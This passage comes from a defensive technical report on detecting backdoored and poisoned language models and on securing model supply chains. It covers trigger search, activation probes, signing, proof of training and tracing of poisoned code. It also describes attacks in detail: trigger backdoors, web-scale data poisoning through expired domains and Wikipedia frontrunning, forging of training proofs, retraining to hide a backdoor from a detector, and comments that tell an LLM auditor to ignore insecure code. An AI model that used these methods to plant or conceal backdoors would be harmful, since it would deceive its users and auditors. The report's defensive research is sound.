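| DeepSeek, as published: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method did clearly better than chance on all eight backdoors (the first eight rows). For the Harry Potter model, no group of prompts matched the trigger exactly, but prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts obsessive about other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. An auditor who noticed both near the top of the list could guess the combination and test it.

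Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. OLMo's perfect score depends on a single group about grading criteria, and they advise readers to discount it. For the two Llama 2 Trojans, the anchor was only related to the suspect model. Any two models with separate safety training will differ somewhat on harmful requests, and these backdoors also involve harmful requests. Some groups will rank highest even if the model is clean, so the auditor has to check whether they point to anything real.

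The researchers also tried to evade their own method. An attacker can't know exactly what the reference will look like, but can guess that it will resemble the anchor $a$. They therefore retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the anchor:

$$
L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^s(x)-h_l^a(x)\big\rVert_2^2
$$

The set $S$ contained near misses, such as calm questions about Harry Potter, either alone or together with ordinary prompts. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger.

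| Prompts in $S$ | $\lambda$ | Trigger works | Payload appears when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
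| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The table supports the claim that hiding the signal makes the backdoor less reliable, which is weaker than the paper's claim that an attacker can't hide it without sacrificing the backdoor. An auditor who read the top 5% of the list, or 26 groups, would miss the Harry Potter group in the row where the trigger still works 48% of the time. Even a 13% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Misfires may be a bigger problem for the attacker, since users could report them. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

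The method also depends on having a clean anchor. If an attacker poisoned a base model during pretraining and the defender used it as the anchor, both models would contain the backdoor and the difference between them could disappear. The test prompts must also include something close to the trigger. This is easier for an obsession with Harry Potter, which has many related topics, than for a password or a random string, which has none. The signal was strong when the researchers supplied such a trigger, but a defender who doesn't know it may have nothing useful to put in the test set. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

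### Features that detect a trigger but don't control it

After finding a suspicious signal, testers may want to remove the backdoor by deleting whatever carries it. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, seem suited to this. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature that responds to a trigger also causes the payload.

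Researchers looked for backdoor features in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it switch to German. The researchers trained autoencoders on the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward layers that follow it, and the residual stream that collects both. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. Then they removed those features to see if the trigger stopped working, or activated one on a clean prompt to see if the output language changed.

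In a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, all three parts had features that identified the French trigger almost perfectly. But in one of the attention autoencoders, deleting such features had no effect on the backdoor, and adding one produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream, deleting the selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, deleting features in the residual stream reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature from the residual-stream autoencoders almost never made the model switch to German. The researchers suggest that this is because the model had seen too little German.

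A feature that only detects the trigger is still useful for raising an alarm. But if a company deleted the feature and assumed the backdoor was gone, the backdoor could still work and the alarm might no longer go off when the trigger appeared.

It's also much easier to find these features when the trigger is known. Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, as a defender would have to. This time they found features in the same layer that switched clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time, so a shortage of German text can't fully explain the earlier failure. But any bilingual model may have such features, so they aren't evidence of a backdoor. Inserting these autoencoders largely disabled the backdoor on its own, so the researchers couldn't test whether deleting the features would remove it. TrojAI's evaluators had tried something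 similar on a model with the trigger "playfully" and found no feature they could attribute to the backdoor. The harmless word "talkative" changed the active features about as much as the trigger did.

A clean copy of the model makes the search easier. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained an autoencoder on the differences between a small model's activations before and after poisoning. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but it caught just 25% of them. No feature could have caught more, because each counted as active only on its top 125 of the 2,500 samples (5%), and 500 samples contained the trigger. The feature may therefore separate triggered prompts from clean ones better than the 25% figure suggests. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose it from thousands of features, so this was not a blind test either.

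### Who can look inside a model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use all of these methods in principle. A probe needs the least computation, only a few extra calculations while the model is running, and produces one number per request, which the company could send to its SIEM with the rest of the request log. Activation matching needs a suitable anchor, enough hardware for a short training run for each suspect, and somebody to interpret the list. Few SOCs have anyone who can do that. A public repository could do this work once for everyone who downloads a model, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* proposes an automatic check on each upload, but nobody has built one yet.

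Customers of a closed model can't run these tests, because the provider's interface doesn't return weights or activations. Only the provider, or an outside examiner it gives access to, can run them. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before critical use. For a closed model, that body would need access to the weights.

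Before signing a contract, the customer should still ask the provider which tests it ran on the exact version it serves, which clean model it used for comparison, and how often the same tests flag models known to be clean. The customer should also ask whether the provider repeats the tests after every update, including updates to the customer's own fine-tuned version. The provider could also run a probe on live requests and return the score with each answer, so that the customer's SOC could set its own alarm threshold.

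These answers would help a customer whose provider is honest but may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. They offer little protection against a dishonest provider, which could test a clean model and serve a different one.

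## What can cryptographic provenance prove about data and models?

Anyone who has the files of two models can use cryptography to check whether the files are identical. Cryptography can also show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what happened to it, and government guidance on AI security recommends keeping such a record. Checking provenance doesn't involve looking for a backdoor, so nobody has to recognise one, but the check also can't show that a file was clean to begin with.

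### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. There are about $10^{77}$ possible hashes, and nobody has found two files that share one. A user who knows the right hash can therefore detect any change to a 100-gigabyte model by hashing it and comparing 64 characters.

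The user still needs to get the right hash, because an attacker who replaces a file can also replace a hash posted next to it. Digital signatures deal with this because only the publisher has the secret key needed to sign the hash. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, describes how Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, does this. Sigstore hashes the content, signs the result, and bundles the signature with the certificate or public key that a user needs to check it.

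An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. It identifies the file by its hash and adds a claim, such as "our training server produced these weights on 3 May from this code and this dataset". A valid signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it. The claim can still be false if the signer lied, made a mistake or lost control of the key.

### Eight records and one root

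A Merkle tree lets a user efficiently check a few records in a dataset that may have billions. The publisher hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the publisher to every record.

A toy version has eight records and three-digit hashes. The rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results, and keep the last three digits. An attacker could easily defeat this rule, but it is easy to check by hand. The first two records have the hashes 412 and 087, so the pair gives $3\times412+7\times87=1{,}845$, which becomes 845.

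| Level of the tree | Original dataset | Dataset with record 6 altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight records | 412, 087, 953, 230, 618, 175, 344, 709 | 412, 087, 953, 230, 618, **531**, 344, 709 |
| Four pairs | 845, 469, 079, 995 | 845, 469, **571**, 995 |
| Two halves | 818, 202 | 818, **678** |
| Root | 868 | **200** |

The publisher signs the root, 868. Somebody later alters record 6, which changes its hash from 175 to 531. A user who downloads the altered dataset calculates a root of 200, and the check fails. If the publisher also provides the rest of the tree, the user can find the altered record by following the mismatched hashes down from the root.

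A user who has only record 6 can check it with three other numbers from the tree: 618, 995 and 818. For a dataset of a billion records, 30 numbers would be enough.

Now suppose an attacker poisons record 6 before the publisher builds the tree. The record's hash is 531 from the start, so the publisher signs a root of 200. Every user who downloads the dataset also calculates 200, and the check passes.

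### What $60 of expired domains could do

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found real datasets that were open to both kinds of change. They studied ten large image datasets whose maintainers, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, publish a list of web addresses, usually with captions, instead of the images themselves. Every user downloads the images from those addresses, and the image at an address can change after the maintainer lists it.

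In what Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain that appears in a dataset's list of image URLs and serves poisoned images from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

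The researchers simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and training a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of trials. In a second attack with the same number of images, a chosen picture was wrongly treated as unsafe in more than 90% of trials. These attacks targeted particular pictures and didn't plant a trigger, but the paper cites earlier work in which poisoning as little as 0.001% of the data was enough for attacks such as planting a backdoor.

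To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer publishes one for each image and users discard any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check hashes. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Although two older face datasets already had hashes, most of the popular download scripts didn't check them.

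Strict checking also rejects a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A perceptual hash tolerates these small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

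The hashes also have to be computed from the original images. A maintainer who adds hashes years later and hasn't kept those images can only hash what each URL serves now. If an attacker has already bought the domain in a URL, the new hash will authenticate the attacker's image.

Hashes don't help against the second attack in the study, frontrunning, which changes the content just before the maintainer copies it. English Wikipedia makes a snapshot of its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, and many language models are trained on these snapshots. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day, so an attacker can estimate to within about an hour when it will copy a particular article. The attacker edits the article shortly before then. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the corrections take more than an hour, and by then the snapshot may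 already contain the edit.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into about 1% to 25% of articles in other languages. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates. However, an attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents could succeed at a rate far below 6.5%. The snapshot's hash would still be correct, because the file is exactly the one Wikipedia released.

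The proposed defences against frontrunning change the editing process. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which the researchers say would protect about 89.5% of them from a single badly timed edit. It could also delay each snapshot by a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they undo from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out.

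### From the data source to the running model

A complete record of a model would need a document for each step from the web page to the server. The same limit applies at every step, because each document can be valid even if the model is poisoned.

| Record | What a valid one proves | How a poisoned model can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content credential on an image or other file | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer created the poisoned content |
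| Dataset manifest | The user has the same records that the maintainer listed | The poison was there when the maintainer made the list |
| Signed build record | A particular service reported that it made these weights from this code and data | The data was poisoned, or the report is false |
| Model signature | These are the files that a particular publisher signed | The publisher signed a poisoned model |
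| Bill of materials | Nothing by itself; with a signature, what the publisher listed as components | A listed component is poisoned, or the list leaves one out |

Content credentials, which follow an open standard called C2PA, attach a signed history to a media file. This history can record the camera or program that made the file and later edits. Software that processes the file may remove the credential, so a missing one isn't evidence of tampering. Most of a language model's training data is ordinary web text, which seldom carries credentials, so they are of little use for checking it.

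Signed build records come from conventional software development. In-toto provides a format for attestations about each step of a build, and SLSA defines levels of protection for the build process. At the higher levels, the build service signs the record, so a developer can't simply make one up. For some software, an outsider can also repeat the build and check that the result has the same hash. This rarely works for a large model, because training it twice on different hardware usually gives slightly different weights.

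The main standard for signing the finished model is OMS, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The signing tool lists the files in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry gives the file's path and hash. One signature covers the whole list and goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model.

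Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore with an existing online identity. When checking a Sigstore signature, the user has to specify whose identity to expect, because an attacker can also validly sign a poisoned model. A user who checked only that the signature was valid would accept a signed copy of a lookalike such as PoisonGPT.

The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past a signature on the weights alone by using the templates and metadata around them. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack. According to the paper, this practice is rare on open repositories, where people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

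Legitimate changes to a model are a more common difficulty. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so somebody has to measure and sign the model again. The same applies to quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. The signed model and the running model can therefore differ, as the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) says. Even if the developer signed the original, a company that runs a volunteer's quantized copy can't check it against the original by hash. The company could repeat the conversion itself, if it has the original and the exact settings, or trust an attestation from the volunteer.

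A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX, one of the main formats, covers models and datasets and is an international standard, ECMA-424. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and another format, SPDX, record a model's history without verifying it cryptographically. A bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers a poisoned dataset, because a company with good records can quickly find which of its models used it.

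### More signing than checking

Until recently, hardly anyone signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2 million uploaded changes on Hugging Face in 2023, of which 1,240 were signed. Of those signatures, 296 were valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes. On Maven Central, a Java software repository, 97.1% of files had signatures because the repository requires them. About 27% of those signatures failed verification, mostly because the keys were missing, expired or otherwise unusable.

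The same study found that the major 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds had no discernible effect on signing rates. The repositories' rules seem to matter more than publicity about attacks.

OMS has since made signing easier, and some large publishers use it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another large repository, has also integrated OMS. These examples don't show how common signatures are on Hugging Face today.

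Signature checking has lagged behind. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a paper on how servers load models, verifying a signature when a server downloads a model "remains manual". An add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers, can check a model's signature before the model starts, and Red Hat includes the add-on in a product. A company that used it could send every failed check to its SOC. These alerts would be much clearer than most of those in the earlier sections, because a failed check would mean that the files or the signature were not what the company had approved.

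Records of training data are less developed. In April 2025, Google (2025) described extending signatures to datasets as a future goal. OMS can cover dataset files in a release, but Maruseac and colleagues said details of training data sources were still to come. Sharif writes in a draft that Sigstore's model signatures don't cover the origin of training data, and that no system in production signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version. Such a signature would help a customer who suspects a provider of switching models, but the customer would also need a reason to trust whatever signed the answer.

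### Did these weights come from this data?

Suppose a developer publishes a signed dataset and a signed model, and says it trained the model on that dataset, but secretly added 250 poisoned documents during training. Both hashes are correct, but the only evidence linking the model to the dataset is the developer's statement.

An auditor could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. The new weights would probably differ slightly even if the developer was honest, because different processors round numbers differently. The auditor would then have to decide whether a small difference came from rounding or from 250 extra documents.

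Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally to settle who had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, with a record of the settings and the order of the examples. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the next $k$ steps, and accepts that part of the record if the result is close enough to the next saved copy:

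$$
\lVert \hat W_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert\le\delta
$$

Here $W_{t+k}$ is the developer's saved copy and $\hat W_{t+k}$ is the auditor's. The tolerance $\delta$ has to be large enough to allow for rounding.

The amount of computation the auditor does depends on how much of the run it repeats, but the developer has to store every copy. For a model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 26 gigabytes, and 1,000 copies take 26 terabytes. The auditor also needs access to the training data, which many developers want to keep secret.

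Spot checks can easily miss a small amount of poison. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. If the developer added all the poisoned documents in one interval, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. If the documents are spread over 250 intervals, the auditor has about a 92% chance of choosing at least one. But one extra document among thousands may change the weights by less than $\delta$, so repeating that interval might not reveal it.

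Researchers have also shown that developers can forge these records. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues described ways to produce an acceptable record with less work than real training requires. Several members of the original team published further attacks a year later in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Forgers can exploit the tolerance, because a false record only has to be approximately right.

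*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any method of convincing an auditor which data produced a model. One of the paper's checks relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just seen. If the developer claims to have used a certain batch between two saved copies, the later copy should predict that batch unusually well. The developer must also commit to the random numbers that set the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards. The researchers report that their checks caught all known attacks on proof of learning. They experimented with small language models such as GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights.

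This check can show that a developer didn't use data it claimed to use, but with a backdoor, the developer has used data it didn't declare. The auditor can't test how well the model remembers a document the auditor has never seen, so finding undeclared data still depends on repeating parts of the training.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove both the tolerance and the need to share the data. It proves cryptographically that somebody did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret numbers involved. The developer commits to the dataset with a hash, then proves that a stated training procedure, applied to that dataset, gives exactly these weights. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. The developer has to train the model in arithmetic suited to the proof, so the calculation is exact and rounding doesn't matter.

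The problem is how long the proof takes to generate. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested a proof system on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step, on 16 images, took 15 minutes to prove, so a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The finished proof was only 1.63 megabytes and took 0.13 seconds to check, however long the training had been. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported less than a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size, but it proved each step separately.

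A language model with 13 billion weights has 1,300 times as many as either network. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per weight, it would train on about 260 billion tokens. Even systems much faster than these would be far from practical for a model of that size.

Secure hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program they ran. If that program also hashes the training data and the final weights, the statement can connect the data to the weights. Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection.

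A perfect proof of training would still be valid even though the dataset contains the poisoned record 6. It would show that the developer used the eight declared records and nothing else. That would still help an investigator who later saw the model misbehave, because the cause would have to be in those records, the training code or the starting weights.

### Tracing bad code to the files that taught it

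Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present a tool for such an investigation, called CodeTracer. They imagine a company that has fine-tuned a code-completion model on public code, some of it poisoned. A user reports that the model has written something insecure. The company still has the fine-tuning data but didn't keep a record of how each file changed the weights during training. CodeTracer looks for the responsible files in three stages:

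1. **Fingerprint.** A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the insecure code. It writes a structured description of the vulnerability, the general form of the code, and ways in which an attacker might disguise it. It also extracts the insecure snippet.
2. **Search.** CodeTracer splits every training file into functions and uses a second model, UniXcoder, to turn each function into a list of numbers. Functions that do similar things should get similar numbers. It compares them with the numbers for the insecure snippet and keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
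3. **Attribution.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In the search, the score of a training file $d$ with functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ is

$$
\mathcal H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\operatorname{sim}\big(f_\theta(\hat c),f_\theta(d_i)\big)
$$

where $\hat c$ is the insecure snippet, $f_\theta$ is UniXcoder and sim is the cosine similarity. Because the score uses the best match in the file, an attacker can't hide an insecure function by surrounding it with harmless ones.

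The main tests used 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needs several versions of each poisoned file. They covered eight attacks and three vulnerabilities: unsafe web page templates, web requests that don't check the server's certificate, and programs that accept connections from any network. CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files. It took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported completion.

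Removing the files it flagged cut the backdoor attacks' success rates from 17–89% of test prompts to at most 3%.

Gao and colleagues also tested two attacks aimed at CodeTracer. One padded the insecure function with irrelevant code to make it harder to find, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. The other added comments telling the language model to ignore the insecure part, and CodeTracer missed 2%.

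CodeTracer wrongly flagged only 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files, but its false-positive rate is bound to be low because its last stage examines only 500 files. With 20 poisoned files, even flagging all 500 would have meant wrongly flagging about 480 clean ones, or 0.6%. In every test with 20 poisoned files, most of the files it flagged were clean. This doesn't matter much if the company only wants to delete the flagged files, but it does if the company wants to accuse whoever wrote them.

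Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises the related concern that a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean test files include enough examples of the three unsafe patterns, which are common in ordinary code.

The paper reports that CodeTracer still missed at most 2% of the poisoned files among 8 million clean ones. If clean files that resemble the reported snippet were as common there as in the smaller test, there would be at least 2,500 of them for 500 places. The result therefore depends on the poisoned files resembling the snippet more closely than most of those clean files do. An attacker who copied a common mistake exactly might be harder to trace.

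Provenance records would make CodeTracer's results more useful. A signed root hash from the time of training lets the company confirm that it is searching the dataset the model was trained on, and that nobody has since deleted the incriminating files. If the dataset manifest also records where each file came from, investigators can look for other files from the same account. Bills of materials can then show which other models used those files.

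The company also has to receive an honest report. An attacker could invent a bad completion to cast suspicion on someone else's code, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports before acting on them. They also assume the base model was clean. If the backdoor came with a downloaded model, the company could search its own fine-tuning data and find only harmless examples that resemble the bad completion.

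## What do current security tools and standards cover, and what do they lack?

Most companies will rely on commercial security products and the standards their customers or auditors expect, rather than build their own trigger search or activation probe. Both the products and the standards now cover AI systems in some detail, but they mostly address the accounts, files and text around a model rather than what its weights have learned.

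### What a SOC can buy

Posture-management tools search a company's cloud accounts and code repositories for models, datasets and AI services. They list what they find and flag risky settings, such as a training dataset that anyone can edit. This inventory contains names, versions and permissions, so a poisoned model and a clean one can look identical in it. Many products also scan model files for malicious code, but these scans don't reveal a learned backdoor either. If somebody else finds a backdoor, though, the SOC can use the inventory to look up where the model is running.

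Run-time filters check prompts and answers, usually with fixed rules and a second model trained to recognise prompt injection, private data or harmful text. A filter can block a payload even if nobody suspects a backdoor. It might well stop an answer that contains a password, but would probably let through a subtle vulnerability in code. The filter's model can also have a backdoor, like the *ToxScreen* models that labelled dangerous prompts as safe.

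The large cloud security suites can raise alerts about the AI services a company uses, for example when a filter detects a prompt injection or an account suddenly sends far more requests. These alerts appear in the same console as all the others. However, they depend on request logs, account activity and filter results, so they can also miss a backdoor in the model.

*How to Secure AI and Find the Gaps in Your Security Operations* (Zoldjalali, 2026), a blog post from the security vendor Darktrace, proposes twelve tests of a SOC's tools. In one, the SOC creates a new user account, makes it do something odd and checks whether other tools treat it as risky. None of the tests involves a poisoned model. The closest one changes a service account's behaviour for 24 hours, which a poisoned assistant might also do if its payload took unusual actions. A SOC could add its own test by training a small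 model to read a decoy password file when it sees a chosen phrase, then running the model in an isolated environment and checking which alerts appear.

Of these four kinds of tool, only backdoor scanners are designed to find out what the weights have learned. Published tests, such as Microsoft's and the TrojAI trials, show that they can find planted backdoors. But those tests covered research tools, and a commercial product based on the same ideas would need separate testing. A buyer could ask the vendor to scan models it has never seen, including at least 60 clean ones. If the scanner flagged none of the 60, the buyer could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below about 5%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which at the same confidence level rules out only rates above about 21%.

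Buying scanners that work in different ways may also help. Reese and colleagues report that combinations of detectors from several TrojAI teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

Buyers should check what a vendor means by poisoning. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, argues in its explainer *Data poisoning* that the threat is no longer theoretical, and gives two examples. In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. In a 2025 study, replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to repeat medical errors. The first involved malicious code and the second was a research experiment, so neither shows an attacker using a model with a hidden trigger.

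### What the frameworks ask for

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS, from the non-profit organisation MITRE. It now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones (MITRE, 2026). NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

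In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign partners issued guidance on securing AI data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, includes data and model poisoning in its top ten for language-model applications. In Europe, the main document is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). According to Wired-Gov, it builds on a British government code of practice, which the government plans to update to match.

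| Document | What it covers on poisoning | Is it binding? | Does it set a pass mark for a backdoor test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | Descriptions of data poisoning and backdoor triggers, with possible defences | No | No |
| NIST taxonomy | Definitions of the types of poisoning, including backdoors, and a review of defences | No | No |
| NIST draft profile | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and the actions AI systems take | No | No |
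| CISA and NSA guidance | Records of where data came from, and checks with hashes and signatures | No | No |
| OWASP top ten | Checks on data sources and suppliers, and monitoring for odd behaviour | No | No |
| British code of practice | Supply-chain security, testing and monitoring | No | No |
| EN 304 223 | Principles for the supply chain, documentation, testing and monitoring | Not by itself | It leaves methods of evaluation to a companion document, TS 104 216 |

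ETSI adopted the European standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline doesn't apply to companies that use AI. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A customer could still require compliance in a contract.

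PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the technique of poisoning training data with the maturity label "realized", which means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The technique includes every kind of data poisoning, so the label isn't evidence that anyone has attacked a company with a backdoored model.

It would be hard to set a meaningful pass mark for backdoor scans today. A rule that a model must pass a scan is of little use unless it also specifies how often that scanner catches backdoors in similar models, and TrojAI's detectors were very sensitive to how a model had been trained. A more useful standard could require the tester to publish the scanner's version and its results on known clean and poisoned models of the same type. Reese and colleagues also call for standard methods of testing AI security.

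The NIST draft is the easiest of these documents for a SOC to use, because it follows a framework many SOCs already know and gives each task a priority from 1 to 3. It gives priority 1 to monitoring what AI systems receive, produce and do. Megas and colleagues also suggest logging AI traffic separately, so that an analyst can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. That would help with the coding assistant described earlier, which worked with the developer's permissions.

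Two parts of the draft are poorly suited to catching backdoors. One recommends that companies test defensive AI tools before deployment and block any whose safety or quality drops, but a backdoored tool would normally pass the tests. In the other, Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to monitoring outside AI providers but see no need for AI-specific measures, because the monitoring methods "remain the same". Ordinary supplier monitoring would not show that a provider had replaced its model, or that the model behaved differently when it received a trigger.

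These details may change. Public comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and shows that NIST was still reviewing comments late in the year. NIST's summary of a January workshop lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes. NIST is also adapting its detailed catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

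### The records an analyst would need

MITRE's second catalogue, D3FEND, links attacks to defences through the things they affect, such as files, processes and network traffic. According to its entry *Poison Training Data*, the resulting weakness may be hard to detect. The entry doesn't yet list anything that the attack affects, so an engineer writing a detection rule would have to work out which records to collect.

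At least four kinds of record would help:

| Record | What to log | What an analyst could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model loading | Hashes of the weights, adapter, tokenizer and configuration, and the name of the server | Whether this is the approved model, and where else a flagged model is running |
| Training run | Hashes of the starting weights, data and finished model, with the code version, settings and account | Which change could have introduced the backdoor |
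| Output confidence | The longest run of near-certain tokens and the lowest average entropy in each answer | Whether the model may have recited a memorised payload |
| Tool calls | The command, file or web address, and the request that led to it | What the payload did and which systems it reached |

Each request also needs an ID that appears in all the run-time logs. Without it, EDR may show that the assistant opened a network connection, but the analyst would have to guess which prompt caused it.

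Confidence records can be small. If a model writes a million 500-token answers a day, storing the 20 most likely tokens at every step, at eight bytes each, would take 80 gigabytes a day. Storing only the two numbers in the table for each answer would take about eight megabytes a day. The company could keep the full probabilities only for answers that look suspicious.

Megas and colleagues recommend logging requests, responses and other relevant measurements for models that run on a provider's systems. The customer could also log the model version the provider reports, but would have to trust that it is correct.

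Analysts also need to know from an alert what to check. "Model anomaly, score 0.93" gives a SOC almost nothing to investigate. A useful alert would include the model's hash, the suspected trigger, the settings used, and a result such as "18 of 20 answers contained the same download command with this phrase, and none did without it". It should also give the detector's false-positive rate on similar clean models. The NIST draft is technology-neutral, so companies have to choose these fields themselves.

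Even a correctly recovered trigger can be hard to recognise. TrojAI's evaluators built FEUD, a tool to make image triggers easier for people to interpret. It calculates a patch that produces the payload, has a second model describe the patch in words, and uses an image generator to redraw the patch so it looks more natural. In a 2024 competition, 100 people saw triggers recovered by various methods and tried to identify each from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

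FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition, but its results varied widely between triggers. Among the 12 triggers that competitors knew in advance, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture and 3% an apple. Participants chose from a list of options, which an analyst would not have.

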